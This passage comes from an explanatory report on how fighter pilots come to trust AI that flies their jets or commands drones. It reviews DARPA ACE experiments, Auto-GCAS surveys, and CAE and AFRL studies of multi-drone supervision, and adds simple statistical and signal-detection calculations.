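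A high ratio may mean that the pilot is afraid of what the AI will do, or that he is prudent, since fighter pilots learn to keep looking for enemies whoever is flying. He may also be bored because the task is too easy, or looking at the horizon to settle his stomach. A low ratio may mean that he trusts the AI, or that he is struggling with a difficult task. He may also keep looking at the screen because it is hard to look up in a five-g turn, when his head and helmet weigh five times as much as usual.

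SoarTech's displays make the ratio even harder to interpret. If a pilot can see on his visor that the AI is winning, he can check on the AI without looking at the other aircraft. His ratio could then fall even if he trusted the AI no more than before, unless researchers counted glances at the visor as checks.

Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by playing back a video of the flight and asking the pilot why he looked up each time. They could also stop using attention as a stand-in for trust. Smith and Schnell (2026) measured the two separately in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by ACE. In their view, the pilot should give the AI enough attention for safety and the rest to his other work. By that standard, the best ratio is above zero even when the pilot trusts the AI.

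### Bodily signals and workload

A pilot who distrusts the AI may work harder because he is trying to watch it while doing his own task. Taylor lists heart rate, eye tracking and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, among the signals that could help measure trust. To estimate workload from such signals, researchers generally record them during tasks of known difficulty, then look for similar patterns in flight.

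One common measure is how much the time between heartbeats varies. This variation tends to fall as mental effort rises. If three successive intervals are 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the average change from one to the next is 55 milliseconds. If they are 600, 605 and 598 milliseconds, the average change is only 6 milliseconds, which could indicate greater effort.

Flying a fighter raises a pilot's heart rate sharply, with or without AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a pilot whose heart rate averaged 50 beats per minute at rest, rose to about 120 during takeoff and reached nearly 160 in defensive dogfighting practice. Pilots also tense their muscles in hard turns to keep blood in their heads, which is strenuous. A pulse of 160 in an AI-flown jet would therefore be weak evidence of whether the pilot trusted the AI.

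In the University of Iowa thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) looked for other influences on workload, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on his displays. Researchers would have to allow for these before they could attribute a high workload to distrust. They could test for distrust more directly by repeating the same maneuvers and telling the pilot that a person was flying one time and AI the other. If his workload was consistently higher when he thought it was AI, distrust would be a much more likely explanation.

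In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory left bodily signals out of their trust measures because they doubt that these signals measure trust at all and think they have more to do with stress.

### Task scores and questionnaires

If a pilot trusts the AI, he should be able to concentrate on his second task and do it well. Suppose he gets 90 percent of the task right when another pilot flies, but only 72 percent when the AI does. Distrust could explain this one-fifth drop. But he may also have been sick or short of practice, or the AI may have flown more roughly than the other pilot, making his screen hard to read. A high score can also be misleading, because a pilot who never looks up may do the task perfectly while the AI flies him into danger.

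Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust, but a pilot can't fill one in during a dogfight. If he answers afterward, he has to give a single rating to a fight in which his trust may have risen and fallen several times, and the result may affect his answer.

Highland and colleagues used questionnaires to validate their faster indicators of trust. If the indicators agree with the questionnaires, they probably reflect the trust that pilots would report. For ACE, that is useful only if reported trust also predicts how pilots behave.

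### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues tested this with 17 active-duty Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators sat at a computer and monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could turn on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

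Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about how readily they trusted automation in general. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item checklist about the automation they had just used. Aviators who were more trusting in general gave higher ratings after the trials, but neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, or whether they turned it on by themselves or in response to a prompt.

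The task made much more difference. Each task came up 68 times (17 aviators in four trials). The aviators turned on automation without a prompt 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

These results are a reason not to use questionnaires to decide whether a pilot is ready to let AI fly, but they are too weak to show that stated trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation usually has to be about 0.48 or higher to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The aviators were also in no danger, and stated trust might matter more in a jet, where a pilot who relies on a bad AI could die.

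The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Their trust could still have been well calibrated under Okamura and Yamada's rule. An aviator handling four tasks might succeed at one of them only 60 percent of the time without help, and he would then be right to use either version. Judging his choices would require knowing how well he did each task on his own.

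Performance was better with more automation, but aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well. If so, a pilot could hand over the flying and still feel just as busy. A high workload would then be a poor sign of distrust, and ACE could not assume that a pilot who stops flying can give the battle his full attention.

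Aviators turning the automation on unprompted was also more strongly associated with leaving it on for a long time than turning it on when prompted. In ACE's trust experiments, the AI was normally in control from the start of the dogfight, and the pilot chose whether to take over. A pilot who can decide when to hand over the jet might behave differently.

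## What pilots did when AI seemed to fly their aircraft

Most of the published evidence on how pilots behaved with ACE's AI comes from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Its founder, Tom Schnell, started by studying car drivers. In the late 1990s a luxury-car company asked him to measure how much people enjoyed its vehicles, so he put sensors on drivers' faces to detect smiles and frowns. Each kind of sensor stored its data differently, so he built software to combine the data. By 2019, when DARPA asked for proposals, the laboratory had been recording pilots' bodily responses for more than a decade, according to Halpern.

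### A battle game in a simulator

In May 2021, Halpern watched an Air National Guard pilot take part in one of the laboratory's experiments. The pilot sat in a simulator that Schnell called "the bathtub", wearing electrodes that recorded his heartbeat and a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a cockpit. The researchers told him that AI would fly the aircraft through a series of dogfights. As a stand-in for battle management, he was to play a simple video game on a display panel, in which his eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. An eye tracker recorded when he looked up to see what the AI was doing, and for how long. He could stop any fight by paddling off.

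The pilot did not know that the researchers had set up some fights for him to win and others to put him in danger. This was the main strength of the design, because they knew how dangerous each fight was and could tell whether paddling off showed good judgment or needless worry.

Katharine Woodruff, a researcher working with SoarTech, told Halpern that for the most part the pilots trusted the AI when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology. The overall result is encouraging, but Woodruff's summary did not include the number of pilots, the number of fights or the share of correct decisions.

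"Took over" also overstates what the pilots did. In the session Halpern saw, the pilot never flew the aircraft. When he called out "paddle", the fight ended and the researchers reset the computer. In combat he would have to fly out of trouble himself, perhaps with an enemy already behind him, and he might reasonably leave a losing AI on if he expected to do worse. The experiment could therefore test whether pilots recognized danger, but not whether they knew when they could fly better than the AI.

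The game was also a weak test of battle management. Halpern calls it rudimentary, and another part of ACE was developing a more complex version. SoarTech and Dynetics were building an interface for the mission commander's task, but the trust research focused on the dogfighting AI, according to Halldale.

### The pilot who paddled off too soon

In the pilot's first fight, the enemy came up behind him and prepared to shoot, so he stopped the fight. He later stopped another fight, although he was in no imminent danger and his aircraft could have reached a good attacking position. When Woodruff asked him why, he said he had seen the enemy starting to turn toward him. He thought the AI was "cool", but he wanted to find out what was too conservative and what would get him killed.

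One of Schnell's graduate students, who had helped design the experiment, told the pilot that he had "completely violated the construct of the experiment". The AI had been doing well enough not to get him killed, but he hadn't let it do its job. The student said that to make him a battle manager in thirty years, they would need to "push that behavior in the opposite direction".

The student had a point, because a pilot who stops the AI whenever an enemy turns toward him will not do much battle management. But this pilot had used the AI for less than an hour, and he lost nothing by stopping it. The main flaw in his approach was that once he stopped a fight, he could not find out whether the AI would have won it. A wary pilot can keep stopping an AI that would have been fine and never see the evidence that he was wrong. This pilot would have learned more by letting the fights run, which he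 could safely do in a simulator.

Pushing pilots to be more patient also has a cost. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing such decisions, separates how well a person can tell danger from safety from how readily he reacts. Let $H$ be the share of dangerous fights that a pilot stops and $F$ the share of safe fights that he stops. His ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

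where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

Suppose a pilot stops 95 percent of the dangerous fights and 40 percent of the safe ones, which gives him a $d'$ of about 1.9. The researchers then persuade him to be more patient, and he stops only 20 percent of the safe fights. If his ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed, he will now stop only about 85 percent of the dangerous ones. He interrupts the AI half as often in safe fights but misses about three times as many dangerous ones.

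To halve the needless stops without missing more dangers, he would need a $d'$ of about 2.5, which would require better information. SoarTech's displays were meant to provide it. Phil Chu, a science adviser to ACE, told Halpern that showing pilots what the AI would do in the next four seconds would give them "a very long time".

### Nine pilots in flight

The laboratory also ran experiments in flight, using L-29 Delfins, two-seat Czech-built jet trainers. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* dates the program's first test flights to March 2021. In real flight, a pilot could no longer assume that a mistake by the AI would be harmless.

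In October 2022, Highland and colleagues reported on nine pilots and nine dogfight scenarios. The Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the research and supplied the pilots. Each pilot worked on a mission-manager task and monitored the AI agent that was supposed to be flying. The researchers concluded that disengagements, the cross-check ratio and workload could all indicate trust during a flight, and that questionnaires supported this.

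That result is useful for measuring trust, but it offers little evidence about whether the pilots judged the AI correctly, because Highland and colleagues had not yet sorted the trust they measured into too much, too little and the right amount. The abstract also gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how closely the signs of trust matched the questionnaires.

Nine pilots are a small sample. If each of them flew all nine scenarios, there were 81 fights, but a pilot who looks up often in one fight will probably look up often in the next. For estimating how pilots behave on average, 81 such fights are worth only about

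$$n = \frac{81}{1 + 8\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two fights by the same pilot. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 24 fights. If each pilot behaved exactly the same way every time, it would be nine.

The design is better for comparing scenarios, because the researchers can compare each pilot's results across them. Even then, they would need a consistent pattern. If the scenario made no difference, seven or more of the nine pilots would change in the same direction by chance about 18 percent of the time, and eight or more would do so about 4 percent of the time.

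Pilots from the Test Pilot School are also unusual because they train to evaluate unfamiliar aircraft and look for faults. They may therefore check on an AI more than a squadron pilot would, although a squadron pilot with no experience of experimental software might find the AI more alarming.

### Who was really flying

At a conference, Highland said that a pilot who starts a fight with ACE's AI switched on is trusting an algorithm with his life, Corridor Business Journal reports. *Automating Flight Control*, an article about DARPA's progress in 2021, explains that in the L-29, however, a safety pilot on board flew the jet by carrying out the AI's commands. The pilot under study was supposed to feel as if the AI was flying.

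Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, after the man behind the curtain. It let the researchers study pilots in flight before any agent was ready to control a jet, and the safety pilot could refuse a dangerous command. He could also fly much the same fight for each participant, which made the participants easier to compare.

But it probably made the AI easier to trust. Heron's agent changed its controls about ten times a second in simulation, while a person takes around a quarter of a second to react to something he sees. A safety pilot would therefore smooth out an agent's rapid corrections and would be unlikely to copy its strangest maneuvers exactly. The participants may have been reacting to AI tactics as modified by a human pilot. They also knew that a trained pilot a few feet away could rescue them.

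This is a serious problem for estimating how much pilots would trust a real agent, but a smaller one for comparing two displays, because the same person secretly stands in for the AI with both.

### Workload during the fight

A pilot may still be fully occupied at times even when he is no longer flying the aircraft. In his master's thesis at Iowa, which Schnell supervised, Thompson studied which phases of a dogfight raised or lowered the human pilot's workload while an autonomous pilot was in control, and how the AI and the displays could help. The public abstract describes these aims but doesn't include the results.

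Looking at workload by phase makes sense because an average can hide short peaks. Suppose a pilot rates his workload at 4 out of 10 for most of a one-minute fight, but at 9 for the ten seconds around a head-on pass. His average is under 5, so he seems to have plenty of attention to spare. But if one of his drones needs a decision during those ten seconds, he may miss it.

Software could hold back routine messages, such as a drone's fuel state, until the pass was over, but not a warning that a new enemy was heading for the tanker. If Thompson's approach showed regular peaks in workload, designers would know when a battle manager needed another person or an AI to cover for him.

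### Guiding the pilot's attention

Smith and Schnell tried to change what pilots paid attention to. In an experiment published in January 2026, pilots did tasks related to the battle during live combat maneuvers, with AI agents "simulated to be in control of the aircraft". The pilots did this with and without a new system for calibrating attention, while the researchers tracked their eyes and heads. With the system, the pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the AI more and had a lower workload.

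This is the most relevant of the Iowa results for ACE's argument, because it suggests that a pilot can divide his attention better with help. The tasks were also part of the combat scenario, which makes them a better stand-in for battle management than an unrelated game. But the abstract gives only the direction of these changes, not their size. A rise in performance from 70 to 72 percent would matter much less than one from 70 to 90. Practice could also explain some of the improvement if the pilots generally flew without the system first.

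The increase in trust is harder to interpret than the other two results. The system guided the pilot's attention but did not make the AI fly better. If the pilots had trusted the AI too little before, more trust was an improvement, but if they had trusted it about the right amount, the system led them to trust it too much.

How much attention the AI needs depends on how quickly a fight can go wrong. Let $w$ be the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the moment when it is too late to fix, $r$ the time the pilot needs to recognize the problem and respond, and $g$ the length of a glance. To catch every problem, he has to begin a new glance at least every $w - r$ seconds, so checking takes up at least this share of his time:

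$$\frac{g}{w-r}$$

If a pilot has four seconds of warning, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and glances at the AI for 0.8 seconds at a time, he has to spend 32 percent of his time on it. Eight seconds of warning would reduce that to 12 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a display that warns the pilot earlier could free more of his attention than one that merely reminds him to look up. Even with a good agent, he can't stop looking unless something else will alert him in time.

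A simulator study at Georgia Tech illustrates the danger of looking away. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), non-pilots worked with an automated pilot on a surveillance mission at sea. One version followed a route and relied on the person to steer around enemy ships, while the other avoided the ships by itself. With the simpler version, 70.3 percent of participants correctly answered a question about what was happening around them, compared with 44.4 percent with the more capable one.

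The more capable version also led to less damage to the aircraft, so the participants' lower awareness did not make the mission less safe overall. But they would have been less able to step in if that version had failed. A battle manager has less time than someone on a surveillance flight to work out what has gone wrong.

### The test that is still missing

No published test has had a pilot manage a battle from aboard a jet while AI flew it in a dogfight. The pilots in the L-29 had a battle-management task, but a person was flying the jet. AI did fly the X-62A in its dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the pilots aboard were switching between AI agents to evaluate them.

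The trust flights that DARPA planned for the X-62A in 2023 might have closed this gap. According to DARPA, they were to follow an "ACE Trust Capstone" that the Test Pilot School hosted in late January, in which researchers used simulators to study how well pilots and agents worked together. DARPA's later announcements about the dogfights and the VENOM aircraft include no results from the trust flights or the capstone.

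The X-62A could support such an experiment because it has two seats. One pilot could direct simulated drones while the other acted as safety pilot. The researchers could compare fights flown by an AI agent with similar fights flown by the safety pilot, and see whether the battle manager looked up more or made worse decisions when AI was in control. If he did about as well in both, the Iowa results would be much more convincing.

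### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS

Fighter pilots have long experience with one system that actually takes the controls, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto-GCAS. Its false alarms made test pilots wary during development. The Air Force brought it into its fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and researchers interviewed pilots before and after that date.

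Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. To learn when a pull-up would annoy pilots, engineers had asked them to fly toward the ground and recover when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system now waits until 1.5 seconds before the last moment a pull-up could save the jet, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g.

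Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which doesn't work as well. At 500 knots, a jet loses about 34 meters of altitude in 1.5 seconds in a 5-degree dive and about 330 in a 60-degree dive. A fixed height that left enough time in the steep dive would cause constant false alarms in the shallow one.

The 15 test pilots also liked the maneuver because it was what they would have done. Some of ACE's agents did worse by that standard, taking head-on shots that pilots learn to avoid or dodging missiles in ways that made the crew sick. A pilot may find it hard to tell whether an unfamiliar maneuver is brilliant or a mistake.

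In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the same group to graph their initial and current trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. The eleven who did so generally began with too little trust for the capability they saw. They ended close to the ideal line, where trust matches perceived capability, but still slightly below it.

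Koltai and colleagues call this healthy skepticism, and it sounds like the calibrated trust that ACE wanted. But the graph used the pilots' own opinion of the system's capability, so a pilot who greatly overrated the system and trusted it completely would have been exactly on the ideal line. The test pilots had also helped to develop Auto-GCAS, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more positive about it.

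Squadron pilots are better evidence. The psychologist Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory led surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots over three years, between 2015 and 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarizes the results:

| Year of the study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto-GCAS | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
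| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and some units flew with it switched off. That changed in the second year, when a video of it saving a student pilot spread among pilots. Pilots had also begun to practice with a related system that performs the recovery when they ask for it, so they knew what the recovery felt like.

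Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. Their trust rested mainly on training, on colleagues' stories and on that video. Peter Hancock, the psychologist who compared AI in a dogfight to an air bag, told Halpern that trust is "gained in teaspoons and lost in buckets", but here one dramatic rescue did a great deal of good in a short time. (The sample also shrank by almost half, so some of the rise could come from wary pilots dropping out, though that is unlikely to explain all of it.)

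Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) judged in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots already trusted the system appropriately in its first year. That fits with Lyons's finding of moderate trust, since pilots had good reason to be cautious about a new system with early errors. Pilots often blamed its faults on hardware, so a broken part didn't damage the reputation of the whole design. They may find it harder to excuse a neural network this way, because nobody can point to the part that failed.

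Trust also changed how some pilots flew. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would affect their flying, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons, two arrowheads on the display that move toward each other as the jet nears the ground and meet when the system pulls it up. The chevrons warn of the maneuver, but a pilot can also use them to see how low he can safely go.

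By the third year of Lyons's study, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing, when a jet dives to fire at ground targets. Lyons lists this among the signs of growing acceptance. The chevrons may well have made strafing safer, but this use also shows that pilots will find their own uses for a warning display. If an ACE display showed that the AI had a 90 percent chance of escaping, a pilot might start taking risks he would otherwise avoid.

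Auto-GCAS requires much less trust than ACE does. It takes control for a few seconds when the pilot would otherwise probably die, then gives it back. When it works, everyone can see that it has saved an aircraft. A dogfighting agent would be in control for the whole fight, and after a win, the pilot would still not know whether he could have done better himself. Its developers might also have changed it since his last flight. The Auto-GCAS record shows that fighter pilots can come to accept a machine that takes the controls, but they would probably take longer to accept ACE's agents.

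### Two hundred hours in a light aircraft

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a person aboard. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied a small two-seat airplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. Ribbit, a Toronto company that employs several of the researchers, developed the software. The tests produced about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, compared with roughly 30 hours of AI flying in the X-62A over ten months.

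Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed videos and flight data and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment. They also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust they needed to leave it in control. In this model, a person intervenes when the threshold exceeds his trust. Greater danger can raise the threshold, so he may switch off a system that he trusts as much as before.

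The threshold for trusting the software was very low during taxiing, but pilots still sometimes took over because it drove more gently than they did and they grew impatient. The engineers saw nothing wrong with how it taxied. On takeoff, pilots kept a hand over the disengage switch until the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. A sudden dip of the nose just after liftoff caused stress and distrust even when it was safe. The threshold was highest during landing.

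In cruise, the software always kept to its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, and the pilots' trust in it rose slowly over time. But they trusted it less in tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its response. They accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves, although they knew the software had finer control. If fighter pilots react the same way, they may want an AI agent to turn more gently than they would themselves, which would reduce its advantage in a dogfight.

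The trust ratings are weak evidence. Nobody recorded them at the time. The five people worked them out later, partly from when they had disengaged the software and how tense they looked in the videos, so using the ratings to explain the disengagements is circular. The hand over the switch is better evidence, because the camera recorded it and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

The pilot could relax only after the aircraft had reached a safe height and settled into a steady climb. This matters for ACE because a dogfight has no such phase. The aircraft keeps turning hard, sometimes close to the ground or to another jet, and a mistake can be fatal at almost any point. A pilot who behaved as these test pilots did on takeoff would keep one hand near the switch for the whole fight, leaving only the other to direct his drones.

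## People commanding several aircraft

In the Iowa experiments, each pilot supervised only the AI that seemed to be flying his jet. DARPA also wanted pilots to direct several other aircraft. To do that, a pilot has to remember what he told each drone to do, notice when one needs a new order, and keep the drones out of one another's way.

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can keep busy. Let $N$ be the time a drone can work usefully on one order, $I$ the time it takes to give the next order, and $s$ the share of his attention that the person can spare for the drones. The number is about

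$$s \times \frac{N+I}{I}$$

Suppose an order takes 10 seconds to give and keeps a drone busy for 60 seconds. A person with nothing else to do could manage seven drones, and a pilot who needs half his attention for his own jet could manage three. If the fight speeds up and an order stays useful for only 15 seconds, the pilot could manage only one, so the limit is lowest when he most needs help. More capable AI raises the limit by letting a drone work longer on each order, and a better display raises it by reducing the time needed to give one.

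### Searching with four drones and with eight

CAE, a company that builds flight simulators, tested the effect of adding drones in a simulated rescue. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, in which 28 people searched part of Houston for tornado survivors and sent them supplies. Only five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. The participants drew each drone's route on a map, helped by software that sometimes suggested bad routes.

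Participants found 91 percent of the survivors with four drones and 83 percent with eight. They rated their workload at 51 out of 100 with four drones and 57 with eight, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the search area also nearly doubled with eight drones while the number of survivors stayed at 20, so participants may have found fewer because the survivors were farther apart.

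In a 12-minute mission, participants interacted with each drone 8.6 times on average when they had four drones, but only 5.4 times when they had eight. The average time between interactions with a drone therefore rose from 84 seconds to about 135. Total deliveries rose only from about 14.7 to 15.8. Each mission had only 20 survivors, which limited the possible increase, but participants also used just seven of the eight drones for deliveries on average.

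Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research that put the limit for active control at four drones. A combat drone should need less attention than these did, because the pilot would give it a target instead of drawing its route. But the people in this experiment were not flying a jet or being shot at.

### Four combat drones and an F-16

CAE's next experiment, reported in Scielzo and Lin's *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025), added an F-16 simulator. The participants were 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. From the simulator, each used a tablet to direct four collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. The mission was to destroy enemy air defenses, some of which were decoys.

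The drones' combined sensors gave each of five possible targets a confidence score, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could open each drone's own data to check the score. The experimenters made the scores right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In one of the remaining two missions, the first three scores were right and the last two wrong, and the other reversed this pattern.

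Participants rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 in the two missions that began with good scores and 2.4 in the two that began with bad ones. They also identified targets more accurately in the missions that began well. Trust, as reported in a questionnaire after each mission, correlated with accuracy (0.41) and with following more recommendations (0.48). But these correlations combine missions with good and bad advice. Good advice raises both trust and scores, so the two would rise together even if trust had no effect on performance.

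First impressions seemed to last, as trust did not change significantly when the scores became better or worse during a mission. Hartzler and colleagues had found something similar in a fairer test, where every mission had two periods of good advice and two of bad. People who got good advice first accepted good recommendations more than twice as often as people who got bad advice first. A pilot whose drones do well in the opening minutes of a battle might therefore keep following their advice after an enemy begins to deceive their sensors.

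Scielzo and Lin warn that a pilot who distrusts his drones will have a higher workload, micromanage them and perform worse. This is plausible, but the claim about micromanagement comes from earlier work, and neither CAE experiment measured it. The evidence on workload is also thin. People with a higher workload identified targets less accurately (a correlation of −0.45) and followed fewer recommendations (−0.51) in only one of the four missions. Scielzo and Lin suspect that the extra task, avoiding hostile fishing boats, was too easy. In the rescue experiment, trust had no meaningful correlation with performance.

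Researchers could test for micromanagement directly by counting how often pilots replace an order that the drone was already carrying out properly. If distrustful pilots did this more often and lost more drones, that would support the warning.

### One bad drone among four

A pilot commanding several drones may also let his experience with one affect his opinion of the others. In a 2009 laboratory study, Keller and Rice found that errors by one automated aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids beside it. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. One faulty drone might therefore lead a battle manager to stop using three good ones.

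Joseph Lyons, who led the Auto-GCAS surveys, and four colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six simulated missions with four drones, and in four of the missions one drone made an error (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). The faulty drone fell behind the formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper's design slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager told him about it. At the end he chose one drone to attack an important ground target.

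The pilots' trust in the other three drones did not fall significantly. The faulty drone demanded more mental effort, and pilots reported a lower workload for drones they trusted more. This is encouraging for ACE, but a simple comparison with 13 people can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Lagging in formation is also a mild fault, and a drone that locked onto a friendly aircraft might have reduced the pilots' trust in the others too. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result.

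When one drone makes an error, trust in the others may also need to change. Mator and Piper think people should ideally trust each machine separately, which is right if the fault is a broken sensor on one aircraft. But drones often share software, and when they do, one drone's error is evidence about all of them.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an update contains a fault that makes each drone fail on 30 percent of missions, while drones with sound software fail on 1 percent. After one drone fails, the chance that the update is faulty is

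$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.77$$

The chance that the next drone will fail rises from about 4 percent to 23 percent. A pilot who trusted the other three as much as before would be trusting them too much.

The experiment partly tested whether pilots think this way. Some missions mixed two types of drone, SNAKE and LION. Pilots could have blamed a fault on the drone's type, but mixing the types did not significantly affect their trust. Lyons said the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the distinction.

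### Commanding drones in flight

In 2024 Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa tested the battle manager's job in flight. According to The War Zone, a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s. The L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. Lockheed had run two similar tests earlier, but without a person overseeing the AI in real time.

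In the laboratory's earlier trust experiments, a safety pilot had stood in for the AI. In the 2024 trial, the AI sent its commands directly to the L-29s' autopilots, so the trial is better evidence that a person can give orders to real AI-flown aircraft. It is weaker evidence about fighter pilots, because the battle manager used a touchscreen in the back seat of the L-39 and could leave the flying to someone else. Lockheed also gave no figures for his workload, his trust in the AI, or the number of fights won and lost.

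Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics had tried flying with a tablet. "It was really hard to fly the airplane," he said on a podcast, let alone operate its weapons and think about a drone. John Clark, then head of the Lockheed division that ran the trial, thought touchscreens might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but "may not be the end state".

Fighter pilots have since begun to direct real drones. In a training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base, pilots in an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). The job is harder in the F-16C because the pilot flies alone, while the F-15E also carries a weapon systems officer who can share the work.

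On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command one MQ-20 jet drone, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025) called such interfaces "simple and intuitive", but this is a company's description of its own product, not a workload measurement. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, both companies had questioned whether tablets would suit single-seat fighters in the long run. The Air Force nevertheless plans to make the single-seat F-22 its first fighter to control collaborative combat aircraft.

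In another MQ-20 test, the pilot of an F-35 parked on the ground sent commands from a cockpit tablet through a satellite link, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*. The test could show whether the link worked, but not whether a pilot could use it while flying.

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the new collaborative combat aircraft, for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force describing the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives". The drone's software turned these into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The flight tested delegation to a single drone, so it doesn't show whether the pilot could divide his attention among several.

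In these flights, each pilot commanded one or two drones, compared with four in the simulators. The military and the companies announced the flights as milestones but have not released workload figures, so it is impossible to tell how close the pilots were to their limit.

One way around that limit is to have drones coordinate with each other. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reports that Shield AI's software flew several of the new aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range. A pilot who can give one order to a group of four drones has one thing to supervise in quiet periods, but he may suddenly have four if the group splits up or one drone stops responding.

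### Beyond visual range

DARPA's follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to have pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft at these longer distances. It will test several AI agents in flight on the converted VENOM F-16s. By September 2026, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights, and combat beyond visual range was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

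The longer range gives the pilot more time. Two fighters 100 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour take five minutes to meet, although their missiles would arrive sooner. An order to a distant drone can therefore stay useful for longer, so the pilot can manage more drones.

But the pilot has less reliable information. He sees the enemy only as marks on a display, and these marks may be late, wrong or caused by jamming. James Valpiani, AIR's manager until July 2026, told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in such conditions.

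His successor is Patrick Highland, who led the study of trust in the L-29. That experience is relevant, but the study's measures will need to change for drones. A pilot can look out of the window to check on the AI flying his own jet, but he cannot see a drone 50 miles away. He also cannot switch off a distant drone's AI and fly the drone himself, so he would have to give it a new order or call it back. To measure trust, researchers could record how often he opens a drone's sensor data, as participants could in the F-16 simulator, and how often he overrules its plan.

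The decisions also become more complicated as the group grows. There are 24 ways to divide four targets among four drones, one each, and 40,320 ways to divide eight among eight. An experienced pilot would quickly discard most of them, but software can compare them all. AI could therefore take over some of the battle management that ACE had assigned to the pilot.

### AI as the air battle manager

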